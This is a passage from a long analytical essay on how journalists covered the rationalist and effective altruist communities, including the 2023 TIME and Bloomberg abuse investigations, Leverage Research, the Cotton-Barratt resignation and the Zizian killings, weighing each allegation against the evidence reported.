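Metz portrayed the rationalists more as a closed circle with dangerous ideas and powerful friends than as a sect. His headline called the blog a "safe space", and he mentioned that Aaronson had stayed in one of their group houses. Aaronson explained that he had stayed for about two nights with his wife and children. He used the word "cultlike" in his reply, parodying the impression he thought readers would get of people obsessed with "Bayesian reasoning", a method of adjusting beliefs to evidence. Metz did not use openly religious vocabulary until his 2025 article.

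The affair changed how rationalists treated reporters. Aaronson first wrote that he would gladly talk to Metz again. Two days later, in *On standing up sans backbone* (2021), he said he would not, because he thought it would reward bad journalism, but that he would still talk to other journalists. In 2024, some of ZMD's friends likewise said that it made sense to talk to reporters but not to Metz, whom they called "unusually hostile and untrustworthy". Others had become wary of all journalists. One commenter on Aaronson's blog advised people to treat an interview with any journalist outside their circle of trust like a conversation with the police.

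## Investigations of abuse and coercion

In early 2023, TIME and Bloomberg Businessweek published investigations in which women said that men in the effective altruist and rationalist communities had harassed or assaulted them, and that other members had protected the men.

Investigations of abuse and coercion need more checking than profiles do, with witnesses, documents and a reply from the accused. They may also lead to events that readers can verify, such as a resignation or an inquiry commissioned by an organisation. Some of the background was already public, because community members had been posting and arguing about accusations since at least 2018.

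### Brent Dill and Leverage Research

Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival led by Brent Dill, who was well known among Bay Area rationalists. In 2018, women who had been involved with him posted warnings that he was abusive. CFAR said it acted as soon as it learned of the abuse, and admitted it should have learned sooner.

Members were still arguing three years later about what CFAR's leaders had known. In the LessWrong thread *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), one commenter accused the leaders of noticing harmful behaviour by Dill and another man and letting it continue. Anna Salamon replied that she should have been "much quicker on the uptake about Brent", but that she had never considered abuse acceptable. Another commenter objected to the phrase "it has been alleged", arguing that "allegations come with an alleger attached" and that nobody can settle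 an accusation that nobody will own.

Leverage Research, Geoff Anders's private institute, tried to make people more capable by changing how they thought. Its members lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn, then in Oakland, until the original organisation broke up in 2019. While Anders was looking for money for new work, an anonymous writer posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), a list of facts that people close to the group already knew.

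Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account under her own name that October. She wrote that trainers did deep psychological work with people they also lived with or whose funding they decided, and that superiors worked on subordinates but never the reverse. A supervisor had told her privately that there was good reason to think Anders was the best philosopher who ever lived. Members worried that other people could implant harmful, perhaps "demonic", processes in their minds. Those who left signed an informal agreement not to speak badly of the group, and Curzi said she needed years to trust her own judgement again.

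A commenter in the thread on Curzi's essay who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 confirmed much of this. The commenter wrote that members worked about 80 hours a week and planned to turn themselves into people like Elon Musk and take over the world, but had not come across the agreement or any talk of demons. A former member who was a friend of Anders disputed few of the facts in the anonymous list and said Leverage had done some harm. But the former member thought the writer had picked the facts to make the group look like a cult. Nobody in either exchange seriously defended the way Leverage mixed therapy, housing and pay, so that part of Curzi's account is the most reliable.

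### Jessica Taylor and Michael Vassar

Days after Curzi's essay, Taylor (2021), a former MIRI researcher, argued in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that most of what people were condemning at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She described working at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, when its leaders were coming to expect human-level AI within a couple of decades or sooner. Research became so secret that she and her colleagues were told not to ask one another what they were working on. She also met resistance when she wanted to publish an estimate of when such AI would arrive, on the grounds that serious public discussion might bring it sooner.

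Much of Taylor's social life consisted of "debugging", in which people looked for faults in one another's thinking and tried to fix them. She wrote that Salamon did a lot of it and that the more powerful person usually debugged the less powerful one. In October 2017, after taking psychedelic drugs, Taylor had a psychotic break and believed she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She counted at least three other people in the same social circle who had been in psychiatric institutions.

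People who had been there disputed some of this, and Taylor added several of their corrections to her post. One person who had worked at CFAR remembered very little debugging, all of it requested by the person being helped. Another commenter wrote that Salamon had privately agreed that CFAR had this kind of pressure, but that it was about a tenth as bad as at Leverage. Taylor was right about secrecy, since MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default.

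The argument then moved to Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, whom Sam Frank had followed into the community for Harper's. Scott Alexander commented that Taylor had belonged to a circle around Vassar, and that most or all of the people who became psychotic had ties to that circle or to the Zizians. He alleged that Vassar considered society corrupt and tried to "jailbreak" people from it, using intense conversations and often psychedelic drugs, and that his followers discouraged psychiatric treatment. Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this and that, as a psychiatrist, he was biased. He did not think Vassar caused psychosis on purpose.

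Vassar's answer is known mainly from an update Alexander added after they talked. Vassar disagreed with the assessment. They agreed that a cluster of related breakdowns had occurred around 2017 and that Vassar had influenced some of the people, though he may not have been a central member of the group. Alexander still suspected that the trouble had started with Vassar's ideas. Vassar denied this and promised a fuller explanation.

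Taylor pointed out that her critics mocked Leverage for believing that one person could plant harmful things in another's mind, even though some of them were saying that Vassar could drive people mad by talking to them. Alexander conceded that this was "very awkward". He said that even the idea of a cult implies that people can't always reason their way out of someone else's influence.

Many readers seem to have thought that Alexander had refuted Taylor. Her follow-up that December, *Occupational Infohazards*, reported that her post had fallen from above 200 points to 61, while his comment stood at 382. But neither of them could establish what caused her breakdown. By her own account, she had taken drugs, lost days of sleep, feared the people around her and heard at work that careless talk might endanger the world. A reporter could use her post as evidence about working conditions at MIRI,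 but not to diagnose her.

Alexander had already banned Vassar from his blog's meetups, and a Berkeley community centre had banned him too. When a LessWrong post renewed the accusations in April 2026, staff at Lightcone, which runs the site, said they had kept him away from their own events since about 2021. Groups that rent Lightcone's venue, however, choose their own guests.

### TIME's investigation

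TIME published its investigation of effective altruism on 3 February 2023, after interviewing more than 30 current and former members and people who lived among them. Seven women described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Many of them spoke anonymously, because a small number of people and organisations control the best jobs in the movement. The magazine checked their accounts with other people involved and friends they had told soon afterwards, and against documents and screenshots. It did not name the accused men, because women who feared retaliation asked it not to.

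Sonia Joseph, who let TIME use her name, was 22 and starting a career in AI research in 2018 when she met a prominent man in the field, nearly twice her age, at a restaurant in New York. She said he argued that "pedophilic relationships" between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge, and she felt he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed to TIME that Joseph had told her about it. The roommate had not heard the conversation herself, but her confirmation makes it very unlikely that Joseph invented the story for the press. Another woman, who had dated the same man, accused him of sexually assaulting her while she was asleep.

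The longest account concerned a shared house in San Francisco, where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 a former girlfriend accused the man who helped run the house of sexual misconduct. The woman who ran it with him took the accusation seriously and said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. Both women said the other residents then turned on her. The man denied both accusations and told TIME that his co-leader was using them to keep control of the house. The women filed police reports. The police confirmed receiving them but would not describe any action they had taken.

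Residents discussed what to do in a shared document, and TIME quoted one of their calculations. If between 1 and 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, a resident wrote, there was "a probability between 27% and 96%" of living with someone who had done something horrible. These figures are correct for the chance that at least one of about 31 randomly chosen people is guilty. At a rate of 1 per cent, that chance is 1 − 0.99³¹, or 27 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is 96 per cent. But the house needed to decide about one particular man, whom two women had accused, and the calculation did not include the accusations.

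An effective altruist in the house brought in a mediator, Aurora Quinn-Elmore. The female co-leader recalled Quinn-Elmore saying that they should never go to the police and that the worst outcome would be destroying the man's career. In another case, Quinn-Elmore was involved with the accused man while advising on a complaint against him. She told TIME that the women had misrepresented her words, that she believed all the women, and that she often advised against involving the police because it could traumatise people again. She did not consider the second case an official mediation. "I know I didn't handle any of these situations perfectly," she said.

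Julia Wise handled such complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that organises much of the movement. She received roughly 20 a year, ranging from uncomfortable remarks to more serious allegations. She acknowledged that harassment had occurred but questioned whether the movement itself was responsible, asking how anyone could distinguish "a community problem" from "a Bay Area problem".

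### The resignation of Owen Cotton-Barratt

One of the seven women told TIME that an influential man had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, and that she was surprised to learn she would be staying in his home. When she arrived, she said, he told her that he "needed to masturbate before seeing me". Wise knew who he was because the woman had complained to her in 2021. After the article appeared, Wise told the boards of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, that the man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a trustee.

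Cotton-Barratt resigned on 11 February, eight days after publication. His fellow trustees Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues named him in *EV UK board statement on Owen's resignation* and commissioned an outside law firm to investigate. They also reported the matter to the charity regulator, which was already examining Effective Ventures. *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (2024) quotes the regulator's description of their report, filed on 12 February, as concerning an incident that involved a former trustee and took place before his appointment.

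Cotton-Barratt confirmed that the story was about him and apologised. He wrote that he had thought of the woman as a friend and had spoken with her unusually frankly, including about sex. He said he had suggested her for the job but had no say in the decision, and that he was a researcher at the time and only later took on a role matching people with jobs. According to him, he had masturbated before she reached the house and told her about it afterwards. He did not accuse her of telling TIME anything inaccurate. He also disclosed four other occasions when he had expressed attraction to someone and regretted it.

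The law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, her manager Nicole Ross, the former trustee Toby Ord and several women, and read messages from the time. In January 2024 the boards published their conclusions in Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. They found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, in some cases after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case he had kept trying to contact a woman who had asked him to stop. He was confused by the last finding, but called the overall impression "broadly accurate". The boards banned him from their activities for two years, until February 2025, and required him to take training on sexual misconduct. The full report stayed private to protect the women, so outsiders can't judge the evidence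 behind each finding.

The boards also found that Wise's team had made "important mistakes", though not serious enough for disciplinary action. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt, and he sat on the board of the charity that employed her, but no rule required her to pass the case to someone else. She had told the woman about the friendship, and in 2021 the woman had thanked Wise for her help. Wise apologised in the comments on the trustees' statement, where a commenter asked whether anyone would have investigated Cotton-Barratt without the TIME article. Wise hoped that she would eventually have told the board, but wrote that "it's possible I wouldn't have recognized this". The case is one of the clearest examples of press coverage changing what one of these organisations did.

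Another complaint shows the limits of that change. Fran (2026), in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, described how a colleague at CEA wrote and circulated a document in November 2024 that included a sexualised account of her rape, which had nothing to do with her work. Several senior leaders received it and took no steps to protect her for about nine months. According to Fran, one outside lawyer found the document was harassment. A second investigator, whom the board appointed after Fran resigned and appealed, found that it was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

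CEA's chief executive, Zach Robinson, replied publicly that Fran had suffered real harm and that CEA had made "substantial mistakes". He said managers had treated the document as a confidential complaint about someone's behaviour and had not investigated its other contents. The colleague left, and CEA paid a settlement that allowed Fran to write about the case. CEA had already revised its harassment policy once, after mishandling an earlier case.

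### Bloomberg Businessweek's account of the Bay Area

Ellen Huet's article appeared on 7 March 2023, a month after TIME's, and focused more on rationalists and AI researchers. Five women, some anonymous because they feared retribution, told her that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Women who had gone to the police or to community mediators said others then treated them as troublemakers and shut them out, while protecting the men.

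One woman said that a rationalist had introduced her to another man as "perfect ratbait", with "rat" short for rationalist. When she asked about stories she had heard of misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed it as minor compared with the danger of an AI apocalypse. She later went to the San Francisco police to report an AI researcher she had dated. If her account of those conversations is accurate, her peers used a belief about AI to excuse mistreatment, which connects the community's ideas to the alleged abuse more directly than the living arrangements do.

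Joseph also spoke to Huet about what appears to be the same evening in New York. She said the man had called sex between adults and a 12-year-old girl normal, followed her home and insisted on staying the night. He slept on the living-room floor, and she felt unsafe until he left. Because Joseph is in both articles, adding the seven women and the five together would count her twice. The articles may also describe some of the same men.

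The table gives the outcome of the main allegations as of December 2026.

| Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Dill abused women he was involved with | CFAR accepted the warnings and acted on them; what its leaders had known earlier remains disputed |
| Leverage's trainers had power over the people they counselled | Partly confirmed by another person who had stayed there |
| Vassar's influence led to psychotic breaks | Disputed; he denies it, and nobody has established the cause |
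| Cotton-Barratt made inappropriate advances | Confirmed by an outside inquiry and largely admitted |
| The co-leader of the San Francisco house committed sexual misconduct | He denies it; no public finding |
| The mediator discouraged women from going to the police | Partly confirmed; she says she often gives such advice, but disputes their account |
| A prominent man tried to groom Joseph | Her roommate confirmed hearing about it; no public finding |
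| Men assaulted or mistreated the five women in Bloomberg Businessweek | No public finding in most cases |

Most of the allegations without a public finding involve unnamed men. Anonymity protected the women, but it also prevented employers and event organisers from acting on the articles alone. The Cotton-Barratt case moved quickly because Wise already knew his name.

### From individual harm to "cult-like"

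Several of the women told TIME that effective altruism was "cult-like", and one who had joined an older man's polyamorous relationship as a student felt she was "being sucked into a cult". TIME attributed these descriptions to the women, but it also called the movement "something of a secular religion for the young and elite" in its own voice, which prepares readers to accept the women's comparison.

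The reporting shows how a complaint can fail when people work, live and date in one circle. A woman who reports a man may be accusing her housemates' friend, or someone whose recommendation she will need for her next job. Cotton-Barratt wrote that he had paid attention to formal power, such as deciding on grants, but had missed the influence that came from being older and better known. He now thought it had been unreasonable to expect the woman in the TIME story to tell him honestly how she felt. She had told Wise that it was unhealthy for people with power in the movement to be so closely connected.

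A group can have all these problems without being a cult. University departments, churches and family firms also ask friends of the accused to handle complaints. Leverage is the strongest candidate if the test is control over members' lives. It had a revered founder and very long hours, and a member's supervisor could also be their therapist, housemate and source of funding. But Leverage was one institute, and it had broken up before either magazine article appeared. Effective altruism had at least 371 chapters in more than 40 countries, with no membership list or official leadership, and many of its members had probably never been inside a Bay Area group house.

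Taylor herself objected to the word "cult". She thought that applying it to Leverage or MIRI made them seem much worse than ordinary companies, which in her view often damage their employees' mental health too. Her post is therefore weak support for an article that uses the word to set these groups apart.

A reporter would need to know how common abuse is elsewhere to show that effective altruism made it more likely. Wise's 20 complaints a year can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many people were in a position to complain to her, how many of those harmed stayed silent, or how many complaints were about trivial matters. The most useful comparison would come from asking the same questions of effective altruists in the Bay Area, effective altruists in other cities, and people at San Francisco start-ups with a similar age range and male majority. If Bay Area effective altruists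 and start-up workers reported similar rates, and effective altruists elsewhere reported a much lower one, the local technology scene would be a likelier cause than the movement's ideas. One of the women in the TIME article has blamed that scene's shared "hacker houses", which she compared to fraternity houses with billions of dollars behind them and no human resources department.

The claim that polyamory contributed has the same gap. TIME printed a former data scientist's estimate that about 30 per cent of effective altruists were polyamorous, but noted that no current data existed. Even an accurate figure would not show whether polyamorous members were more likely to harass people than monogamous ones. The women's accounts do support the narrower criticism that some men used the argument that polyamory was more rational to wear down women who had already said no.

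## How coverage of the Zizian killings described mainstream rationalism

On 20 January 2025 a US Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a former hedge-fund programmer, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in a shoot-out beside a Vermont highway. Within ten days news sites had connected Bauckholt to the circle around the blogger Ziz LaSota, and had linked that circle to earlier deaths in California and Pennsylvania. Unlike the abuse investigations of 2023, which concerned conduct inside the rationalist community, the killings involved people who had fallen out with it years before, so writers had to decide how much to say about the community.

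### From the reunion protest to the courts

LaSota studied computer science in Alaska and moved to the Bay Area in 2016, hoping to help save the world from AI. Beam (2025) reports in the New York Times article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I.* that LaSota posted on LessWrong, went to CFAR workshops, took long walks with Anna Salamon, CFAR's head, and worried that her own efforts might backfire. She debated the dangers of AI online but never worked on the problem. In 2017 she began recruiting people for a "Rationalist Fleet", a group that would live on boats, avoid Bay Area rents and try to save the world together.

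By 2019 LaSota had turned against both CFAR and MIRI. That November she and several others, in robes and Guy Fawkes masks, blocked the way to a CFAR alumni reunion in the woods north-west of San Francisco. Someone wrongly told the police that the protesters had a gun, and a SWAT team arrived with a helicopter. Police arrested the protesters for trespassing and resisting arrest, among other things. An anonymous rationalist then published a website, zizians.info, to warn people about LaSota.

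The group later moved to a lot in Vallejo, California, and agreed to pay its elderly owner, Curtis Lind, $2,000 a month. They stopped paying when the state suspended evictions during the pandemic. Lind said that in November 2022, as an eviction date approached, he bent down to look at a leaking tap, blacked out, and woke with stab wounds and a sword through his chest. Prosecutors say he shot two of his attackers, one of whom, Emma Borhanian, died. Police found LaSota on the property, although an Alaskan newspaper had printed her obituary after her sister reported that she had fallen off a boat.

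On New Year's Eve someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their Pennsylvania home. Police traced their daughter Michelle, a friend of LaSota's, to a hotel, where they also found LaSota and another associate, Daniel Blank. They released Michelle Zajko and Blank for lack of evidence and charged LaSota with obstruction and disorderly conduct. LaSota disappeared after making bail.

Two years later, on 17 January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death in Vallejo. Prosecutors accused Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old programmer, of killing him to stop him from testifying about the 2022 attack. Three days later, border agents in Vermont stopped a car carrying Bauckholt and Teresa Youngblut. According to an FBI affidavit, Youngblut got out and fired at an agent while Bauckholt reached for a gun. On 16 February, police in western Maryland arrested LaSota, Zajko and Blank, who were living in box trucks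 on someone else's land.

The cases have moved slowly. In February 2026 seven people were in jail in three states awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), an Associated Press report. Zajko had dismissed her lawyer, which delayed the Maryland trial on gun, drug and trespassing charges. In March a federal judge ordered a psychiatric evaluation of LaSota after her lawyer questioned whether she was competent to stand trial on a separate gun charge. LaSota told the court that her lawyer had a conflict of interest and that she wanted to represent herself, The Banner reported. Fenton reported on 12 November that she would represent herself, so the court had presumably settled the question of her competence by then.

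On 24 June 2026, prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents. According to court filings described by VTDigger (2026), a Vermont news site, a neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car arriving at 11.29 p.m. and, two minutes later, a high-pitched voice shouting what sounded like "Mom". Law & Crime also reported an allegation that Zajko had drafted a list of mistakes made during the killings. The district attorney, Tanner Rouse, told reporters, "We don't have a smoking gun." He was certain that Zajko had been in the house and had arranged the deaths, but did not know who her accomplices were or whether she had fired the shots. Zajko had denied the killings the year before, and in a court filing she suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself, though police found no gun in the house.

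No outlet appears to have reported a conviction for any of the deaths by early December 2026. LaSota faces charges, but none is for killing anyone.

### What "linked to six deaths" covers

Since early 2025, most reports have described the group as "linked to six deaths", or in similar words. The phrase is accurate but covers several different kinds of death.

| Who died | When | What happened, by the official account | An associate of the group? | Who faces charges |
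|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian | November 2022 | Lind shot her while tenants were attacking him | Yes | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack |
| Richard and Rita Zajko | 31 December 2022 | Someone shot them at home | No | Michelle Zajko, who has denied it |
| Curtis Lind | 17 January 2025 | Someone stabbed him | No | Maximilian Snyder |
| David Maland | 20 January 2025 | He died in the highway shoot-out | No | Teresa Youngblut, who has pleaded not guilty |
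| Ophelia Bauckholt | 20 January 2025 | A border agent returned fire | Yes | Nobody, as far as reports show |

Two of the six people killed were associates of the group, and in both cases the authorities say the shooter was responding to an attack. Members of the group may have killed the other four, and prosecutors have charged someone with each of those deaths. *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us* (Byron, 2025), an essay for The Nation, states in its first sentence that the group had "allegedly killed at least four people". Read (2025), a newsletter writer who published one of the first long explanations of the affair, wrongly counted "at least six murders". VTDigger's "six homicides" is defensible, because a homicide can be lawful, though many readers will take the word to mean murder.

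Some writers count eight deaths. The extra two are almost certainly Maia Pasek and Jay Winterford, associates of LaSota who reportedly died by suicide in 2018 and 2021. Ratliff (2025), in *Two Violent Years on the Trail of the Zizians*, the print version of a long investigation for Wired, counted six people killed and, separately, two more "presumed dead by suicide". The publisher of Ngo (2026), in *The Zizians*, a book by the right-wing journalist Andy Ngo, combined them into "eight violent deaths". Byron reported that LaSota claimed credit for both suicides, which is a reason to mention them. But they came before any of the killings, and a reader who sees "eight violent deaths" beside the words "death cult" will probably imagine eight murders.

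Writers also made simpler mistakes. Marie Claire's Australian edition put five of the six deaths in 2025, but three people died in 2022 and three in 2025. Byron wrote that Snyder "stabbed Lind to death", without "allegedly", and that Dao and another member were awaiting trial for involvement in Lind's murder. Prosecutors had charged Dao and the other member over the 2022 attack on Lind, which he survived.

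### How writers connected the group to rationalism

The Zizians' plainest connection to mainstream rationalism is that they came out of it. VTDigger mentioned this in a single clause, calling the group an "offshoot" of the rationalist movement. The word is fair, since it conveys both that these people came from the movement and that they had left it. Read was less careful, describing the suspects in Vermont as "Rationalists" and the group as a "transcontinental Rationalist cult", although he went on to report the protest, the warning website and LaSota's quarrel with CFAR.

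Read also tried to explain why rationalism had produced several "cult-like" groups, including Leverage Research and the circle around Michael Vassar. He listed qualities from LessWrong's description of who would enjoy the site, such as curiosity, willingness to admit error and readiness to accept weird conclusions if the arguments seem valid. Each was good by itself, he wrote, but together they described someone "endlessly persuadable by sophistry", because people who feel obliged to answer every argument can't protect themselves by dismissing an idea as nuts.

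The theory is plausible, and some rationalists believe something like it. But a forum's description of its ideal reader is poor evidence of what its readers are like, and thousands of people with these qualities have never joined a dangerous group. Read had spent a week on the subject and told his subscribers that he was relying on documents "assembled by Rationalists and fellow travelers". He called the landlord Carl instead of Curtis. His explanation still spread quickly. Byron quoted its central sentence in The Nation, as did Ingram in *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?*, a blog post whose title presupposes the causal link.

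Byron put more of the blame on Silicon Valley. She argued that the group came from "tech-addled libertarian politics" and from forums that also influenced Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and that isolated young trans people turned to these forums because left-wing organisations offered them so little. She did not know the forums well. She reported that LessWrong had about 500 users in 2023, though more than three times as many people had answered its survey ten years earlier. She also wrote that no other group in Silicon Valley had "allegedly murdered anyone because of" its fear of AI, but the charges against the Zizians, as reporters have described them, do not allege that motive.

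Ratliff, who had followed the case for two years, was unusually open about choosing a frame. He compared his questions to prompts typed into a chatbot, with different versions producing different stories from the same facts: "the world's first AI-inflected death cult", a deranged leader who manipulated people looking for a purpose, or a vulnerable minority pushed to extremes by a society that rejected it. Few of the shorter articles hinted that the facts could be framed in more than one way.

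Beam attended rationalist meet-ups and spoke to dozens of people. His article gives the fullest account of the connection between rationalism and the killings, and most of the evidence against overstating it. He wrote that LaSota had become "an eccentric among eccentrics", with ideas most rationalists reject, and that the killings seemed to owe less to ideology than to revenge and mental illness. A reader who saw only the print headline, "They Fought Against A.I., Then People Started Dying", would have thought the deaths had something to do with AI, the part of the story that Beam's reporting supports least.

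In February 2025, the Guardian's headline called the Zizians "cultlike" and did not mention rationalism. The Wall Street Journal's headline began with the group's expulsion from a Silicon Valley intellectual society.

The Washington Examiner, a conservative magazine and website, changed its description of the group over time. An early explainer, Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ cult case*, referred to a "transgender-anti-fascist death cult" of revolutionary-left activists. In January 2026, Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026) called it a "transgender death-obsessed cult". In October, the summary of Cathell (2026), *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, gave the group "one shared mission: thwarting the rise of artificial intelligence", although the people in jail were the same ones the Examiner had earlier presented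 as anti-fascists. The article appeared four weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put AI risk in the news, which may or may not have influenced the headline.

The description of Ngo's book changed in a similar way within a single month. Its subtitle is *Inside a Trans Death Cult*, but when the magazine Quillette reviewed it that November, the page title of Kay (2026), in *Zizians*, was "Andy Ngo on a Rationalist Death Cult". According to the summary, LaSota turned "AI doom and Roko's Basilisk" into a cult. Kay paired the book with a history of a Prussian sect whose founder believed that two primal beings, one of fire and one of water, had created the universe. LaSota may belong in a long line of strange prophets, as the comparison suggests, but the comparison can't show whether her followers got their strange ideas from LessWrong.

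### Gender identity as the explanation

The first stories about the Vermont shooting blamed immigration. The New York Post's headline mentioned a "migrant suspect", and accounts on X claimed that the killer was an illegal immigrant. Youngblut was an American citizen, and Bauckholt, a German, had a valid visa. When that explanation failed, attention moved to the fact that several members of the group were transgender.

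Byron criticised Ngo's early article for the Post for misgendering nearly every member of the group and repeatedly using the word "biological", and warned that such stories encouraged prejudice while the Trump administration was restricting trans people's rights. In *Inside the trans, vegan death cult*, an essay on the British site Spiked, Mumford (2025) gave gender the same weight as two other causes, describing "a deadly fusion of transgender ideology, apocalyptic 'rationalism' and militant veganism". A columnist for The Spectator Australia complained that Wired's use of female pronouns made it impossible to tell which members were male. The same column called Yudkowsky the "one-time mentor" of LaSota. In Beam's much more detailed account, LaSota read Yudkowsky's fan fiction and took part in his forum, but it was Salamon who took long walks with her.

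The endorsements printed for Ngo's book show that the story could by then be used to blame different targets. The feminist writer Julie Bindel wrote that the book confirmed that "gender ideology is a dangerous cult—and it kills". Another endorser blamed the courts, the media, advocacy groups and "the rationalist community that incubated it". In *The Bizarre Vegan, Trans, and Rationalist Cult*, published in the American Spectator, Díaz considered the group a symptom of a century that had tried to "erase God and leave everything to reason", and did not single out gender ideology or the rationalist community.

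Gender mattered to the Zizians. Beam reported that most of them were transgender or nonbinary, and that they believed trans women had a type of mind especially suited to AI safety research. LaSota taught that the two halves of the brain were separate people, each with its own gender and moral worth. Leaving this out would hide part of what the group believed. But the belief that one's brain contains two people is not common among trans people, and it doesn't help explain the stabbing of a landlord.

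Byron made the strongest objection to this kind of explanation, writing that the group was "not a trans cult, not really". But her opening sentence calls it "a trans vegan cult", and The Nation put "The Trans Cult" in the headline. Anyone who objects to judging all trans people by LaSota's circle should also hesitate to judge all rationalists by it, and vice versa.

### How far rationalism explains the killings

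The case for a real connection to mainstream rationalism begins with recruitment. LaSota met future associates through LessWrong, CFAR and related events, and named her first communal project after rationalism. One member of the circle had dropped out of university to work on AI safety. When police identified Bauckholt, the programmer who died in Vermont, former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor recognised her and wrote on X that she had been "involved with rationalist discourse" and was "somewhat of a Ziz fan". Even in 2025, Beam found a handful of people at a San Francisco meet-up who had known members of the group.

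Some of LaSota's ideas also came from rationalists. *The Zizians*, the warning website preserved as Mojave, opens its chapter on her philosophy with functional decision theory, a successor to the timeless decision theory that Roko used for his basilisk. Functional decision theory supports Yudkowsky's point against the basilisk, that blackmailing someone who firmly ignores threats is pointless. According to Beam, LaSota took an obscure rationalist theory, apparently this one, to mean that one should never back down from a confrontation.

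That is a bad inference even if the theory is right. A landlord who is owed rent goes to court without first working out how his tenants reason, so their determination to resist doesn't deter him and only makes the eventual confrontation worse. The idea still had consequences if LaSota's friends accepted it, and they could hardly have found it outside this community.

The most quoted evidence that the problem extends beyond one group came from Salamon, who told Beam that many people in the movement expected AI either to bring utopia or to "literally kill everybody", and that this was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". The remark is more damaging than an attack on old enemies because she was describing how the wider movement talked about AI, as well as LaSota's circle, and had run one of the movement's central institutions for years. But "a chunk of the way" falls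 well short of calling the movement a cult, and believing that the stakes are extreme doesn't by itself imply that anyone should be violent. The rationalists Beam interviewed rejected even targeted violence, such as bombing data centres, and thought it would harm their cause.

The protesters' leaflet complicates Salamon's explanation. Much of the part that Read reproduced is barely comprehensible, but in it the protesters ask, "Two futures only? Extinction vs Utopia", and then ask why there should be only two. In 2019, at least, LaSota's group was attacking Yudkowsky for the all-or-nothing view of AI that writers would later use to explain the group's violence.

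Yudkowsky gave Beam a different account of what had gone wrong. He said early rationalists thought it important to tolerate weird people, and some of those who came turned out to be "genuinely crazy and in a contagious way among the susceptible". This puts the blame on the community's openness instead of its doctrine, which is convenient for him, since the doctrine is his. But several LessWrong members also thought they should have excluded LaSota sooner.

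Defenders of the rationalists usually point out how few people were involved. Seven are in jail, and the circle numbers roughly a dozen including those who died or went into hiding. Most people who read LessWrong have never met any of them. But several alleged killers in a community of a few thousand would still be a very high rate. A better defence is that the suspects knew one another, so their crimes, if they committed them, form a single cluster and can't be used to calculate a rate. Asterisk's count of perhaps half a dozen strange small groups among rationalists is more useful for judging a general tendency, but only one of those groups has been linked to killings.

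The open hostility between the two sides is stronger evidence. LaSota accused MIRI of covering up sexual crimes, though Byron found no credible evidence of this. LaSota's leaflets said that MIRI and CFAR had "betrayed us". LessWrong banned her, and some event organisers hired guards to keep her group out. After the 2022 attack and the Pennsylvania deaths, someone posted a "community warning" asking people to call the police if they saw her. The website zizians.info had already called her "a master manipulator" and had a chapter on "cult tactics", such as depriving people of sleep and cutting them off from friends. Rationalists were calling the group a cult years before any newspaper did, and much of the press's description of it comes from them.

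Byron credited the warning to MIRI and CFAR. Beam and Ingram attributed it to an anonymous individual, and the archived copy carries the pseudonym Apollo Mojave. The attribution matters because an official warning would mean that the institutions themselves, rather than a worried individual, had recognised the danger and publicly acted on it.

The group's other beliefs also weaken the case. LaSota considered eating meat a holocaust, identified with the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*, and listed categories of people who deserved to be "airlocked", a video-game term for killing. The Associated Press also found anarchist ideas in the group's writings. Radical veganism is fairly common among rationalists, as Read noted, but the theory of the two brain hemispheres seems to have been LaSota's own.

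The victims, a landlord, an older married couple and a border agent who had stopped a car, had no connection with AI. Prosecutors say Snyder wanted to silence a witness, and Rouse said the motive in the Pennsylvania case was difficult to state. Taylor, who had been friendly with some of the group, told Beam that after the attack on Lind the group seemed to her like "a violent homicidal gang", and that she could not see how stabbing a landlord would help anyone build safe AI.

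Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, told Beam that if LaSota had never come across rationalism, the odds that she would be leading a different cult were "like, 55 percent". He offered this guess in the community's defence, but it also implies a 45 percent chance that, without rationalism, she would not be leading a cult.

Rationalism gave the Zizians a place to meet, a shared vocabulary and at least one idea that may have made them more willing to escalate a dispute, but there is little evidence that it made them kill. An article can fairly call the group an offshoot and explain what its members took from rationalism. "Rationalist death cult", however, implies that the killings followed from the beliefs of mainstream rationalists, who had been trying for years to keep LaSota out of their community.

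### What reporters had to work with

Hardly anyone at the centre of the story would talk to reporters. LaSota declined Beam's request for an interview, law enforcement agencies would not comment on a continuing investigation, and most of the lawyers said nothing. Reporters relied instead on LaSota's blog, her friends' posts, Discord chat logs, court filings, and interviews with people who had known the group and were often afraid of it.

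The blog posts and logs are good evidence of what members wrote, but it is much harder to tell what they meant because they constantly borrowed from games, comics and films. A reader of LaSota's blog in 2019 could find threats but could not tell which were serious. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who argued with the group on Discord, said people called them "the incomprehensible cluster".

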